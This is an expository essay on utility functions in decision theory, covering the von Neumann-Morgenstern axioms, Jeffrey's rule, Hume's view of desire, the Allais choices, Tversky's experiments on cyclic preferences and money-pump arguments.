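# When a utility function conflicts with itself, with the agent's values or with what is possible

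## What a utility function is and what it can conflict with

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. Economists use utility functions to describe what consumers buy, decision theorists use them to define rational choice under uncertainty, and philosophers use them to work out how desires relate to beliefs. In all these fields, the function puts everything an agent wants on one scale.

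A utility function can fail as a summary. People complain that someone's utility function is inconsistent, that it conflicts with what the person values, or that no one could achieve its goal. These complaints sound similar but have different causes and call for different remedies.

### Preferences, outcomes and averages

To prefer one thing to another is to find it more desirable, or more worth choosing. An outcome is a way things might turn out, described in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. This can take more detail than one expects. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, describes Emily, who likes a red mug and a blue mug equally, buys the red one more or less at random, and then turns down £1 to swap it for the blue. If outcomes include only which mug she has and how much money, no utility function fits her choices. If the mugs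 have equal utility, she should take the pound, and if the red one has more, she would not have been undecided in the shop. But people commonly dislike parting with what they own, and once the outcome includes "gives up a mug she owns", a utility function can fit her behaviour.

Johanna Thoma points out in *Decision Theory*, a survey of the field, that if this repair is always allowed, no pattern of preferences is inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. The circle disappears if we split a into "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c". The philosopher John Broome's answer is to treat two outcomes as different only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other.

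Agents seldom know which outcome an option will bring, but they can value it by its expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. In Thoma's example, an agent is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean or stay at home. The boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. Living on it has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home has utility 100 either way. The expected utility of living on the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so the expected utility rule favours the boat over staying at home.

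The numbers 200, 20 and 100 can't come from a ranking alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows why with two coin tosses, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first toss has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the four outcomes keep the same order, but the second toss now has the higher average, 5 against 3. Anyone who wants to average utilities therefore needs numbers that reflect the distances between outcomes as well as their order.

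### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived those distances from people's attitudes to gambles. Their example is someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. This person can choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that is equally likely to hold tea or milk. If the person chooses the coffee, the step from milk to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee to tea.

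Lotteries with more finely varied odds measure utility more precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If the traveller finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have utilities 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5, because the zero and the unit are free choices, as they are for a thermometer.

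All this assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), derived the averaging from simpler conditions on preference. In the usual modern statement there are four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
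- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, this stays so when both come mixed with the same chance of the same third thing.

Continuity is the axiom that surprises people, because it implies that an agent would risk death for a slightly better day if the chance of death were small enough. Many people deny that they would risk their lives for $10, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the same people would cross a street, at a small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill.

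The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function from outcomes to numbers such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, because the numbers only describe preferences it already has. This is why von Neumann and Morgenstern could remark that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

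In this form, the result covers only a finite set of outcomes. It also assumes completeness, which means that a person can always either choose between two things or call them equal. The result's discoverers doubted this assumption and thought it might be more realistic to allow that a person sometimes can do neither. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without it.

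The theorem also takes probabilities as given. One participant in *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online discussion about AI safety research, objected that it therefore cannot explain why an agent would use probabilities at all. Another replied that a single source of known chances, such as a well-tested coin, can be used to measure an agent's other probabilities. If someone prefers A to B, and finds a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of B exactly as good as "A if it rains, B if it doesn't", then that person's probability for rain is 60%. This doesn't really answer the objection, because it assumes an agent who already handles chances in the right way. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but it requires stronger assumptions about which options an agent can rank.

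The standard reason to obey the axioms is that agents who break them are open to money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss. Schwarz sets out this argument and then examines it in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*

### A summary of choices or a measure of motives

Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Decision theorists have mostly abandoned that definition. A utility function can represent the preferences of a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades, and it would be odd to define utility in a way that excludes her. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the numbers describe something in the agent's mind or only summarize a pattern in the agent's choices.

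Many economists take the second view. As Schwarz describes it in *Objects of revealed preference*, an agent prefers X to Y if it is disposed to choose X when Y is available. If those dispositions satisfy certain formal conditions, some function assigns X a higher number than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, and economists take that function to be the agent's true utility function. Thoma calls a view constructivist if it treats utility as nothing more than a convenient way to represent preferences. A constructivist can also think of preferences as judgements rather than dispositions. Completeness is almost guaranteed if preferences are dispositions, since a person who has to choose will choose something, but gaps are common if preferences are judgements. For example, someone who has lived in Germany all her life may have no view on how Nebraska compares with Wyoming.

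Thoma uses "realists" for those who hold that utility is a psychological quantity, nowadays usually the strength of an agent's desires. Schwarz takes this view in his lecture notes, where utility covers bodily cravings, moral commitments, terror, love and the wish to be a certain kind of person, whether or not the agent is aware of them. He adds that people's true motives often differ from the ones they believe or say they have, and that the utility function represents the true ones.

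Schwarz argues that an agent's varied motives add up to one number because the agent has to make one choice. It can't take one option on moral grounds and another on emotional grounds, so it somehow weighs the motives against each other. He grants that the precision of the numbers is an idealisation. The argument shows that something settles each choice. A single utility function also requires the same weights to settle every choice, and it is less clear that they do.

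On this reading, an act can have high utility and still be unwise. Schwarz considers a person in an abusive relationship whose partner manipulates her into degrading herself. Her actions may serve her strongest desire, which is to please the partner. Most people would say that she should act otherwise, and Schwarz can agree, because he can fault her desires. If utility meant her welfare, he would have to say that she was bad at pursuing her goals, which seems wrong.

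### Jeffrey's averaging rule

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) treats the objects of desire as propositions, or ways the world might be, although people ordinarily speak of wanting things, such as tea or a hammer. Schwarz defends Jeffrey's view by arguing that someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and would not be satisfied by a certificate of ownership for a cup locked in a safe. People also believe propositions, so Jeffrey could put belief and desire into one calculation.

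The calculation concerns propositions that can come true in more than one way. Suppose a picnic will take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park, and someone likes the first two equally well. How good is the news that it will be in Alder or Buckeye? Adding the two utilities would make this vague news twice as good as the definite news "Alder", which is absurd. The value has to lie somewhere between the values of the two possibilities, and nearer to the likelier one. Jeffrey's rule, for two propositions A and B that cannot both be true, is

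U(A or B) = U(A) × Cr(A given A-or-B) + U(B) × Cr(B given A-or-B)

where U is utility and Cr is credence, the agent's degree of belief. The credences are conditional ones for a good reason. With plain credences, every unlikely proposition would have a utility close to zero, and a thing does not become less worth wanting just because it probably won't happen.

Suppose someone wants to win the lottery so they can travel the world. Winning and travelling has utility 10, winning and staying at home has utility 0, and the person is 90% confident that they would travel if they won. The utility of winning is then 10 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 9. If a doctor forbids long journeys and that confidence drops to 20%, the utility of winning drops to 2. The drop comes entirely from the change in belief, since the person cares about travel as much as before.

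### Basic and derived desires

The wish to win that lottery is a derived desire. It rests on a belief about what winning would lead to. A basic desire does not rest on a belief that its object leads to something else wanted, and the usual example is the desire to be rid of a headache. Schwarz imagines a person with just two basic desires, to be free of pain and to have other people's admiration, and gives the four possible combinations these utilities:

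| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| In pain | 1 | −5 |
| Free of pain | 5 | 0 |

Each cell settles everything this person ultimately cares about, so each is a complete outcome. Schwarz calls the function that assigns these four numbers the intrinsic utility function. It doesn't depend on the person's beliefs. How good being in pain would be overall does depend on them, because "in pain" covers two cells and Jeffrey's rule averages their utilities, weighted by how likely the person thinks each cell is given that they are in pain.

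If the person expects a 50% chance of admiration whether or not they are in pain, pain has utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 and freedom from pain has utility 2.5. If the person comes to believe that all those who suffer win admiration and nobody else does, pain has utility 1 and freedom from pain has utility 0, so the person wants to be in pain. As long as people without pain are never admired, the person prefers pain whenever the sufferer's chance of admiration is above 5/6. Hating pain in the first case and seeking it in the second are consistent, because both attitudes follow from the same table, though an observer could easily mistake them for a contradiction.

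Changes of mind can mislead in the same way. Schwarz describes someone who wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer. The desire changes twice, though the person's feelings about Bob and beer may have been constant for years. So before calling a set of wants inconsistent, one should check whether the conflict is in the agent's basic desires or comes only from a change in the agent's beliefs.

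### Hume's thesis and the saying "not up for grabs"

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argues that basic desires cannot be unreasonable. Through reason we discover how things are and what causes what, he says, but these discoveries move us only if we care about the things in question. He concludes that reason is the "slave of the passions". He also argues that passions do not represent anything. Anger, like being more than five feet tall, does not represent the world, so it cannot misrepresent it.

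Hume allows that people may call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief that something exists, or if the person chooses means that are insufficient for the end. In both cases, he adds, the fault really belongs to the judgement. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious has a derived desire, which stops when someone convinces him that he is mistaken. Hume thinks a preference that involves no false judgement is not unreasonable, even if a man prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or prefers what he himself acknowledges to be his lesser good.

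Jeffrey's rule does not refute Hume, even though it lets one compute a person's beliefs from their desires. In the earlier example, pain has utility −2 and its absence 2.5. If the trivial proposition "pain or no pain" has utility 0.7, the person's credence in being in pain must be 0.4, because no other credence gives that average. But these are utilities of propositions like "in pain", which already depend on beliefs. Hume's thesis was about desires of the kind represented by the four numbers in the table, which Schwarz points out are compatible with any beliefs.

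Most decision theory follows Hume at least in not judging goals irrational in themselves. Alan Hájek writes in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* that Jeffrey's theory puts certain constraints on preferences, including transitivity, but otherwise leaves a great deal of latitude. It isn't meant to fault the man in Hume's example who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. Some philosophers think even these constraints go too far. Others think some goals are irrational in themselves, in which case expected utility theory is at best part of an account of rationality.

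Writers on rationality and AI alignment sum up the Humean attitude by saying that "the utility function is not up for grabs." They mean that decision theory is for helping an agent get what it wants, not for changing what it wants. They usually add that rationality may correct what people thought they wanted if it differs from what they actually wanted or was plainly inconsistent. An earlier wording of this exception covered only logically contradictory wants, on the grounds that nothing could satisfy them anyway. The exception is closer to Hume's view than it looks, because a person who misreports a desire has made a false judgement, and a person whose wants contradict each other has not yet specified a goal that decision theory could help them reach.

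### Four kinds of conflict

The exception for inconsistent wants leads to a puzzle. Suppose, as before, that someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. In a utility function for these preferences, the number for b would have to be higher than the number for a, the number for c higher than that for b, and the number for a higher than that for c. The number for a would then have to be higher than itself. So she has no utility function, not even a defective one, and the phrase "inconsistent utility function" seems to describe nothing.

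Thoma's distinction between the two readings of utility clarifies the phrase. For a constructivist, it can only be a loose way of saying that the preferences fit no utility function. There is then nothing to maximise, so constructivists turn the advice to maximise expected utility into advice to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. For a realist, desires have strengths of their own, so the woman may still have a utility function that her preferences among options fail to follow. This presumes that the strengths are definite enough to be expressed as numbers, which Thoma notes is open to doubt. On both readings, the conflict is among the preferences or between the function and something outside it, not within the function itself. That leaves four claims to distinguish.

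An agent's preferences may fit no utility function because they run in a circle or have gaps. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. He might think about it for weeks and still neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. Preferences with such gaps are called incomplete, and no single numerical ranking can represent them.

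A utility function can also exist but give some options no expected utility. In the St. Petersburg game, which Hájek discusses, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. If each dollar is worth as much as the last, every possible length of the game adds 1 to the average, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. This happens even though there is nothing wrong with how the player ranks the prizes, with more money always better. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't help here because the game has infinitely many outcomes.

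A utility function can also pass both of those tests and have a goal that the agent can't reach. The axioms concern what an agent would prefer, not the feasible set, which is the set of options it can carry out. Savage's theory even has agents rank acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Schwarz's *A desire that thwarts decision theory* describes a person whose only basic desire is not to maximise expected utility. If she knows her own desires perfectly, then arguably all her options always have equal expected utility. Any option she picks then ties for the highest, so she always maximises expected utility and her desire is never satisfied.

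Finally, a utility function may conflict with the agent's stated values, meaning those the agent affirms as propositions. A person may sincerely say that it is good to help sick friends but feel no inclination to visit one. If utility measures what moves her, her utility function assigns the visit a low number. This conflict can arise even if her preferences are consistent, every option has an expected utility, and she could easily visit. Recalculating the utilities would not help her, since they already describe her motives correctly.

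## Testing whether preferences fit any utility function

### Wanting a thing and wanting its absence

Someone furnishing an office may want a painting on the wall and also want the wall bare. Whether this is a contradiction depends on what "want" means. If she prefers the painting all things considered, she can't also prefer the bare wall all things considered. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to the way a person who is confident that it will rain can't also be confident that it won't.

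Schwarz measures desire relative to the utility of something that is bound to be true, such as "there will be a painting or there won't". A person wants the painting if they give it a higher utility than that. Under Jeffrey's averaging rule, the utility of "there will be a painting or there won't" is an average of the utilities of the two possibilities, and two numbers can't both be higher than their average. So no utility function fits a person who, in this sense, wants there to be a painting and also wants there not to be one.

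People who say "I want it and I don't" usually mean that they have reasons on both sides. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to hang a painting. It would brighten the room, but a bare wall would help her concentrate. If she values the colour at 5 and the lost concentration at −3, hanging the painting has a net value of 2, so she hangs it with some regret. One utility function represents all of this. If she can't settle on any weights, her preferences are incomplete, which is a different problem with its own remedies.

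Some people think that there are real contradictions here all the same, and that logic should make room for them. It can seem that her wants depend on circumstances, so that she wants the painting on some days and the bare wall on others. But people do report feeling both at the same moment, especially about matters of taste. The difficulty is that in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person with one pair of contradictory preferences would have every other preference too. This is the "preference explosion":

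1. She prefers a painting to no painting, and she prefers no painting to a painting.
2. So she prefers a painting to no painting.
3. So either she prefers a painting to no painting, or she prefers killing a puppy to not killing one. (If a statement is true, so is that statement with "or" and anything else after it.)
4. Also from step 1, she prefers no painting to a painting.
5. So it is not the case that she prefers a painting to no painting.
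6. From steps 3 and 5, she prefers killing a puppy to not killing one.

The proposed remedy is to give up disjunctive syllogism, the rule behind step 6, which lets us infer Q from "P or Q" and "not P". Logics in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything are called paraconsistent. Supporters of the remedy say that disjunctive syllogism is reliable when there are no contradictions, and that people mistake this reliability for validity. Following the philosopher Graham Priest, they compare it to the principle that a part of a collection is smaller than the whole, which always holds for finite collections but can fail for infinite ones. They also explain what goes wrong in the puppy example. People normally say "P or Q" when they don't know which is true, so ruling out P leaves Q. In step 3, the only ground for the "or" statement was P, so someone who then gives up P has no reason left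 to believe Q.

That explanation is a good one, but the wants themselves don't require a new logic. Step 5 assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y does not prefer Y to X. If "prefers" means a preference all things considered, this rule is correct, but then step 1 is true of nobody. If it means an attraction, the rule is false, because she can be drawn to both the bare wall and the painting, and the argument fails at step 5. Paraconsistent logic might still help someone who has to reason from a person's contradictory statements before finding out what she meant by them, but it wouldn't give her a utility function.

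### Looking for a cycle

Preferences can also be inconsistent as a set even when each one is reasonable by itself. One can test for this by asking which option the person prefers in every pair, drawing an arrow from the less preferred option to the more preferred one, and checking whether any path of arrows leads back to its start. If there is such a path, no utility function fits the preferences.

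With five options there are ten pairs to ask about. If the person has a strict preference in every pair, you only need to look for circles of three, because the options in any longer circle always include three that form a circle themselves. Suppose she prefers b to a, c to b, d to c, and a to d, which is a circle of four. If she prefers a to c, then a, b and c form a circle, and if she prefers c to a, then a, c and d do.

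Sensible-looking habits can produce cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, for her health. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

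The classic money pump, from 1955, exploits a cycle of this kind. In Gustafsson's telling, a university has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because the extra prestige costs her only a little money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean knows her preferences and charges $20 for each change of contract.

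| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship, $5,000 | Assistant professorship, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professorship, $6,000 | Associate professorship, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate professorship, $5,500 | Full professorship, $5,000 | $60 |

She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. The dean can repeat the trades, and after ten rounds she will have lost $600. She might protect herself by refusing to pay even a cent to get a contract she prefers. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y would still prefer X after paying some price for it, however small.

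### The Allais choices

A person whose preferences contain no cycles may still not rank options by expected utility. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In a common version, someone picks an option and then draws one of 100 tickets. The option she picked determines the prize for each ticket.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
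| Option 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2 because they would rather not risk a guaranteed million. Many of the same people prefer option 4 to option 3 because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize is five times as large. These preferences are not circular, since someone could rank the options 1, 2, 4, 3 from best to worst and record that ranking by assigning them the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

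But those numbers can't be averages of utilities for the prizes. Let nothing have utility 0, let $1 million have utility 1, and call the utility of $5 million x. Preferring option 1 to option 2 means 1 > 0.10x + 0.89, so x is less than 1.1. Preferring option 4 to option 3 means 0.10x > 0.11, so x is more than 1.1.

These preferences break the independence axiom. Options 1 and 2 give the same prize as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do options 3 and 4. On the first eleven tickets, option 1 is identical to option 3, and option 2 to option 4. Someone who ignores the prizes shared by both options in a pair therefore faces the same choice twice.

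In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood separates axioms of this kind from structural axioms such as completeness. Transitivity and independence follow from the claim that someone's preferences maximise expected utility, so breaking either one refutes the claim. Completeness is needed to prove that a utility function exists, but for a realist about utility, a person with gaps in her preferences might have one anyway. Wedgwood also argues that rational preferences, as Humeans conceive of them, need not satisfy even transitivity and independence. Gustafsson thinks they must, and that there are money pumps against people who break either.

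### Redescribing the outcomes

All these tests assume that the outcomes are described correctly. Emily's refusal to swap mugs looks inconsistent only if the description leaves out that she would be giving up something she owns. Some psychologists think this matters to people because parting with a possession feels like a loss, and others because people treat their possessions as part of who they are. On Schwarz's view, either motive belongs in her utility function.

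Amartya Sen gives a similar example. Someone offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one. Offered only the small and the medium, he takes the small one. If he cares only about how much cake he gets, his first choice implies that the medium slice has at least as much utility as the small one, and his second implies the reverse, so both choices can maximize his utility only if the two slices have equal utility. His choices also violate contraction consistency, the principle that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. But he may think it rude to take the biggest slice. The medium slice is the biggest only in the second case, so a utility function that includes manners fits both choices.

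The available options can also change a person's beliefs. In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon rather than steak. When the waiter mentions that there are also snails and frogs' legs, which the diner doesn't want, the diner switches to steak. His desires haven't changed, but he now believes the kitchen can probably be trusted with a steak because it serves such dishes.

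Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, drew a stronger conclusion from examples like these, calling the idea of internal consistency of choice "essentially confused". Two statements can contradict each other, but taking the small slice from one plate and the medium slice from another are acts, which don't contradict each other by themselves. To judge whether the choices are consistent, an observer needs to know something else, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. If he is polite, the two choices are consistent. If he cares only about the amount of cake and strictly prefers the medium slice, taking the small one was a mistake.

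Sen's conclusion is hard to reject if choices are the only evidence. This is a problem for economists who treat a utility function as a summary of choices, because they must decide which differences between situations count before they can test whether the choices are consistent. If any difference can count, every set of choices will be consistent.

John Broome limited redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a close variant, in which two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He changed the rule to allow for outcomes so unlike each other that a rational person must neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Broome's rule would treat such outcomes as the same.

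Both limits keep the test from being empty, but not everyone can accept them. A follower of Hume thinks that no basic desire is irrational in itself, and so can't say that rationality forbids caring about what else was on the plate. The Humean has to find out whether this person does care about it, using evidence beyond the choice that needs explaining. If Emily dislikes parting with her possessions, she should also be slow to swap pens and umbrellas. If the cake eater is being polite, he should take the medium slice from the smaller plate when he is alone.

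The Allais choices show how much a redescription can commit someone to. A defender might say that drawing ticket 1 is worse under option 2 than under option 4, because under option 2 the person has thrown away a certain million. Let d be the utility of winning nothing with that regret, and suppose $5 million has utility 1.2. Option 4 then beats option 3 by 0.12 to 0.11, which matches her preference. But option 1 beats option 2 only if 1 > 0.12 + 0.89 + 0.01d, which means that d is below −1. The regret would have to be worse for her than winning a million dollars is good. If $5 million has utility 1.11 instead, d only needs to be below −0.1, which is much easier to believe. Anyone who offers this defence should be able to say how bad the regret is, and we could then check that claim against her other choices.

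### Do people really have cyclic preferences?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles in the laboratory. He started with a rule an employer might use to compare job applicants. Intelligence matters most, but the test scores are unreliable, so if two applicants are within 3 IQ points of each other, the employer picks the more experienced one. Suppose each applicant in a row scores slightly higher and has slightly less experience than the one before. The employer prefers each applicant to the next, but prefers the last to the first once their scores differ by more than 3 points.

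Tversky built five gambles on the same pattern.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The participants saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability were easy to overlook. Tversky expected some participants to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

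He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so he counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. But he chose e over a 85% of the time.

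Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and the violations were significant for five of them by Tversky's statistical test. One participant explained that he chose by the prize when the chances were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The result also depended on how far apart the gambles were in probability and prize. Of 36 other students who took a short version of the test, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, 6 when Tversky made the differences in probability larger, and 8 when he made the differences in prizes smaller.

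In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that majority choices are the wrong way to test whether preferences are transitive. They imagine a student who lets his adviser choose where to meet. She always chooses the place nearest to where she has just been teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. She prefers the alumni center to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking on each day is transitive.

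Their alternative, the mixture model, allows a person's ranking to change from one moment to the next but requires every ranking to be transitive. This is stricter than it sounds. Suppose another adviser chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. Then on at least 80% of occasions he must have both preferences at once, and on those occasions he must also prefer x to z. In general, if P stands for how often he makes a choice,

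P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

If he chooses x over z only 70% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Because this exceeds 1, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain his choices, even though his majority choices contain no cycle. The first adviser passes the test because her sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, six broke at least one of the inequalities, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. The first participant, whose choices look clearly cyclic, broke six of the 20 inequalities, but chance variation could still explain this (p = 0.34). The researchers then ran their own experiment with 18 students not selected for any tendency towards cycles. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair, from three sets: Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for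 inflation, gambles that all had the same average winnings, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. One student broke the inequalities significantly in the two cash sets, and nobody did in the third. Chance alone would produce about this many significant violations if nobody had cyclic preferences.

More recent work has again found evidence of intransitive preferences, but only in a minority of people. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data together with four replications, including the one from 2011. Failing to reject the mixture model does not show that it explains the choices best, so they compared it directly with models that can produce cycles. They found strong evidence against any mixture of transitive rankings for three of Tversky's eight participants. Across all five studies, the evidence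 favoured a model that breaks the inequalities for 27 of the 90 people with usable data. The share in an ordinary group is probably lower, because 13 of the 90 had been chosen as likely to have cycles. In the 2011 data it was one student in 18.

Ranyard and colleagues also found that few of these people ignored small differences in probability the way the employer ignores small differences in IQ. Most seemed to weigh the difference in probability against the difference in prize. Weighing them can also produce a cycle, if a large difference in probability counts for more than the combined weight of the small differences that add up to it.

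Cycles may be more common with other gambles. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in the first, $1, $6 or $8 in the second, and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. If two are played independently, the first pays more than the second with probability 5/9, and the same is true of the second against the third and the third against the first. A person who always prefers the lottery that is likelier to pay more therefore has cyclic preferences, though all three lotteries pay $5 on average. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries around this paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered whether people might instead have transitive rankings that change.

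So some people do seem to have cyclic preferences when the options are suitably arranged, though probably only a minority do with gambles like Tversky's. Under the mixture model, a person whose ranking changes from week to week has a utility function at each moment, but no single function fits all of her choices.

### Does a sure loss prove irrationality?

The professor lost $60 because she took each offer as if it were the last. If she knows in advance what the dean will offer, she can work backwards from the third trade, where she would pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave her with the full professorship and $60 less. She would rather remain an assistant professor, having paid $20, so she refuses the second trade. She makes only the first trade and ends with a job she prefers to the one she had.

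Gustafsson accepts this reply to the standard money pump. He agrees that the exploiter must not know anything that the agent doesn't, since losing money to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. But he describes another series of offers that catches an agent with foresight. The professor holds the full professorship, and the dean announces the whole plan:

1. She can pay $20 now and keep the full professorship for good.
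2. If she refuses, she can exchange it for the associate professorship, free of charge, and that will be final.
3. If she refuses that too, she can exchange it for the assistant professorship, again free of charge. If she refuses this as well, she keeps the full professorship and pays nothing.

She works backwards again. At the third offer she would take the assistant professorship, because she prefers it to the full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and she would take the associate one. So at the first offer she is choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. She prefers the full professorship even after losing $20, so she pays, although she could have kept the same job for free by saying no three times.

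Arranging the offers this way lets Gustafsson show that refusing the first offer is irrational without assuming that the agent would stay rational after a mistake. Accepting any offer ends the series, and at each stage accepting is the rational choice given her preferences. In some other money pumps, she has to predict what she would do after already choosing irrationally, and it isn't obvious that she should trust herself at that point. If her preferences stay cyclic even when small bonuses, such as an extra penny, are added to the options, a longer series of offers can make her pay over $1,000,000 for what she already had.

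One might object that she did nothing wrong, since she couldn't control what she would do later and paying $20 was her best move. Gustafsson agrees that the payment was rational given her preferences. His point is that the structure of those preferences, which she had all along, stopped her from keeping the job for free. He also rejects the reply that "full professorship, minus $20, when I could have kept it for nothing" is a different and worse outcome. By his limit on redescription, it would count as different only if a rational person could care about the difference, and he argues that a rational person could not.

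A critic of such arguments, writing with AI risk in mind, asks why the agent should see the loss as a reason to change her preferences. Someone with consistent preferences would consider it bad to lose money for nothing. But the professor lost the money through a series of changes, each of which she considered an improvement. If being $20 poorer is equivalent to a series of improvements, why should she change her preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements?

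The critic supports this with an example about prices. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is worth both one apple and two apples. By switching between the two prices, she can make almost any bundle of goods equivalent to any other. She could then call it an improvement to make her preferences more consistent, or equally to make them less consistent. The critic adds that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and that they tend to become more consistent over time, which the argument leaves unexplained.

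The argument that the professor ends up indifferent assumes that her preferences are transitive, so that if A is as good as B and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C. Her preferences aren't transitive, so she doesn't conclude that paying $20 for the full professorship is as good as having it for free, and she still prefers to have it for free.

Her own preferences also give her a reason to mind losing the $20. With or without the payment, she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. But she prefers the full professorship without the payment to the same post with it. Paying therefore makes the full professorship worse in one comparison and better in none. For this reason, a rule that Gustafsson borrows for choosing among cyclic options excludes the full professorship with the payment and permits the other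 three options.

This answers part of the criticism, because the professor can recognise the loss as a loss without first becoming consistent. But it doesn't follow that she must change her preferences. She might think that the cycle expresses what she cares about and that $20 is a fair price for keeping it, or that no dean will ever make her such an offer. Gustafsson replies to complaints about small losses that a payment of any size matters as a sign of irrationality. That won't persuade someone who doubts that this kind of irrationality is worth correcting.

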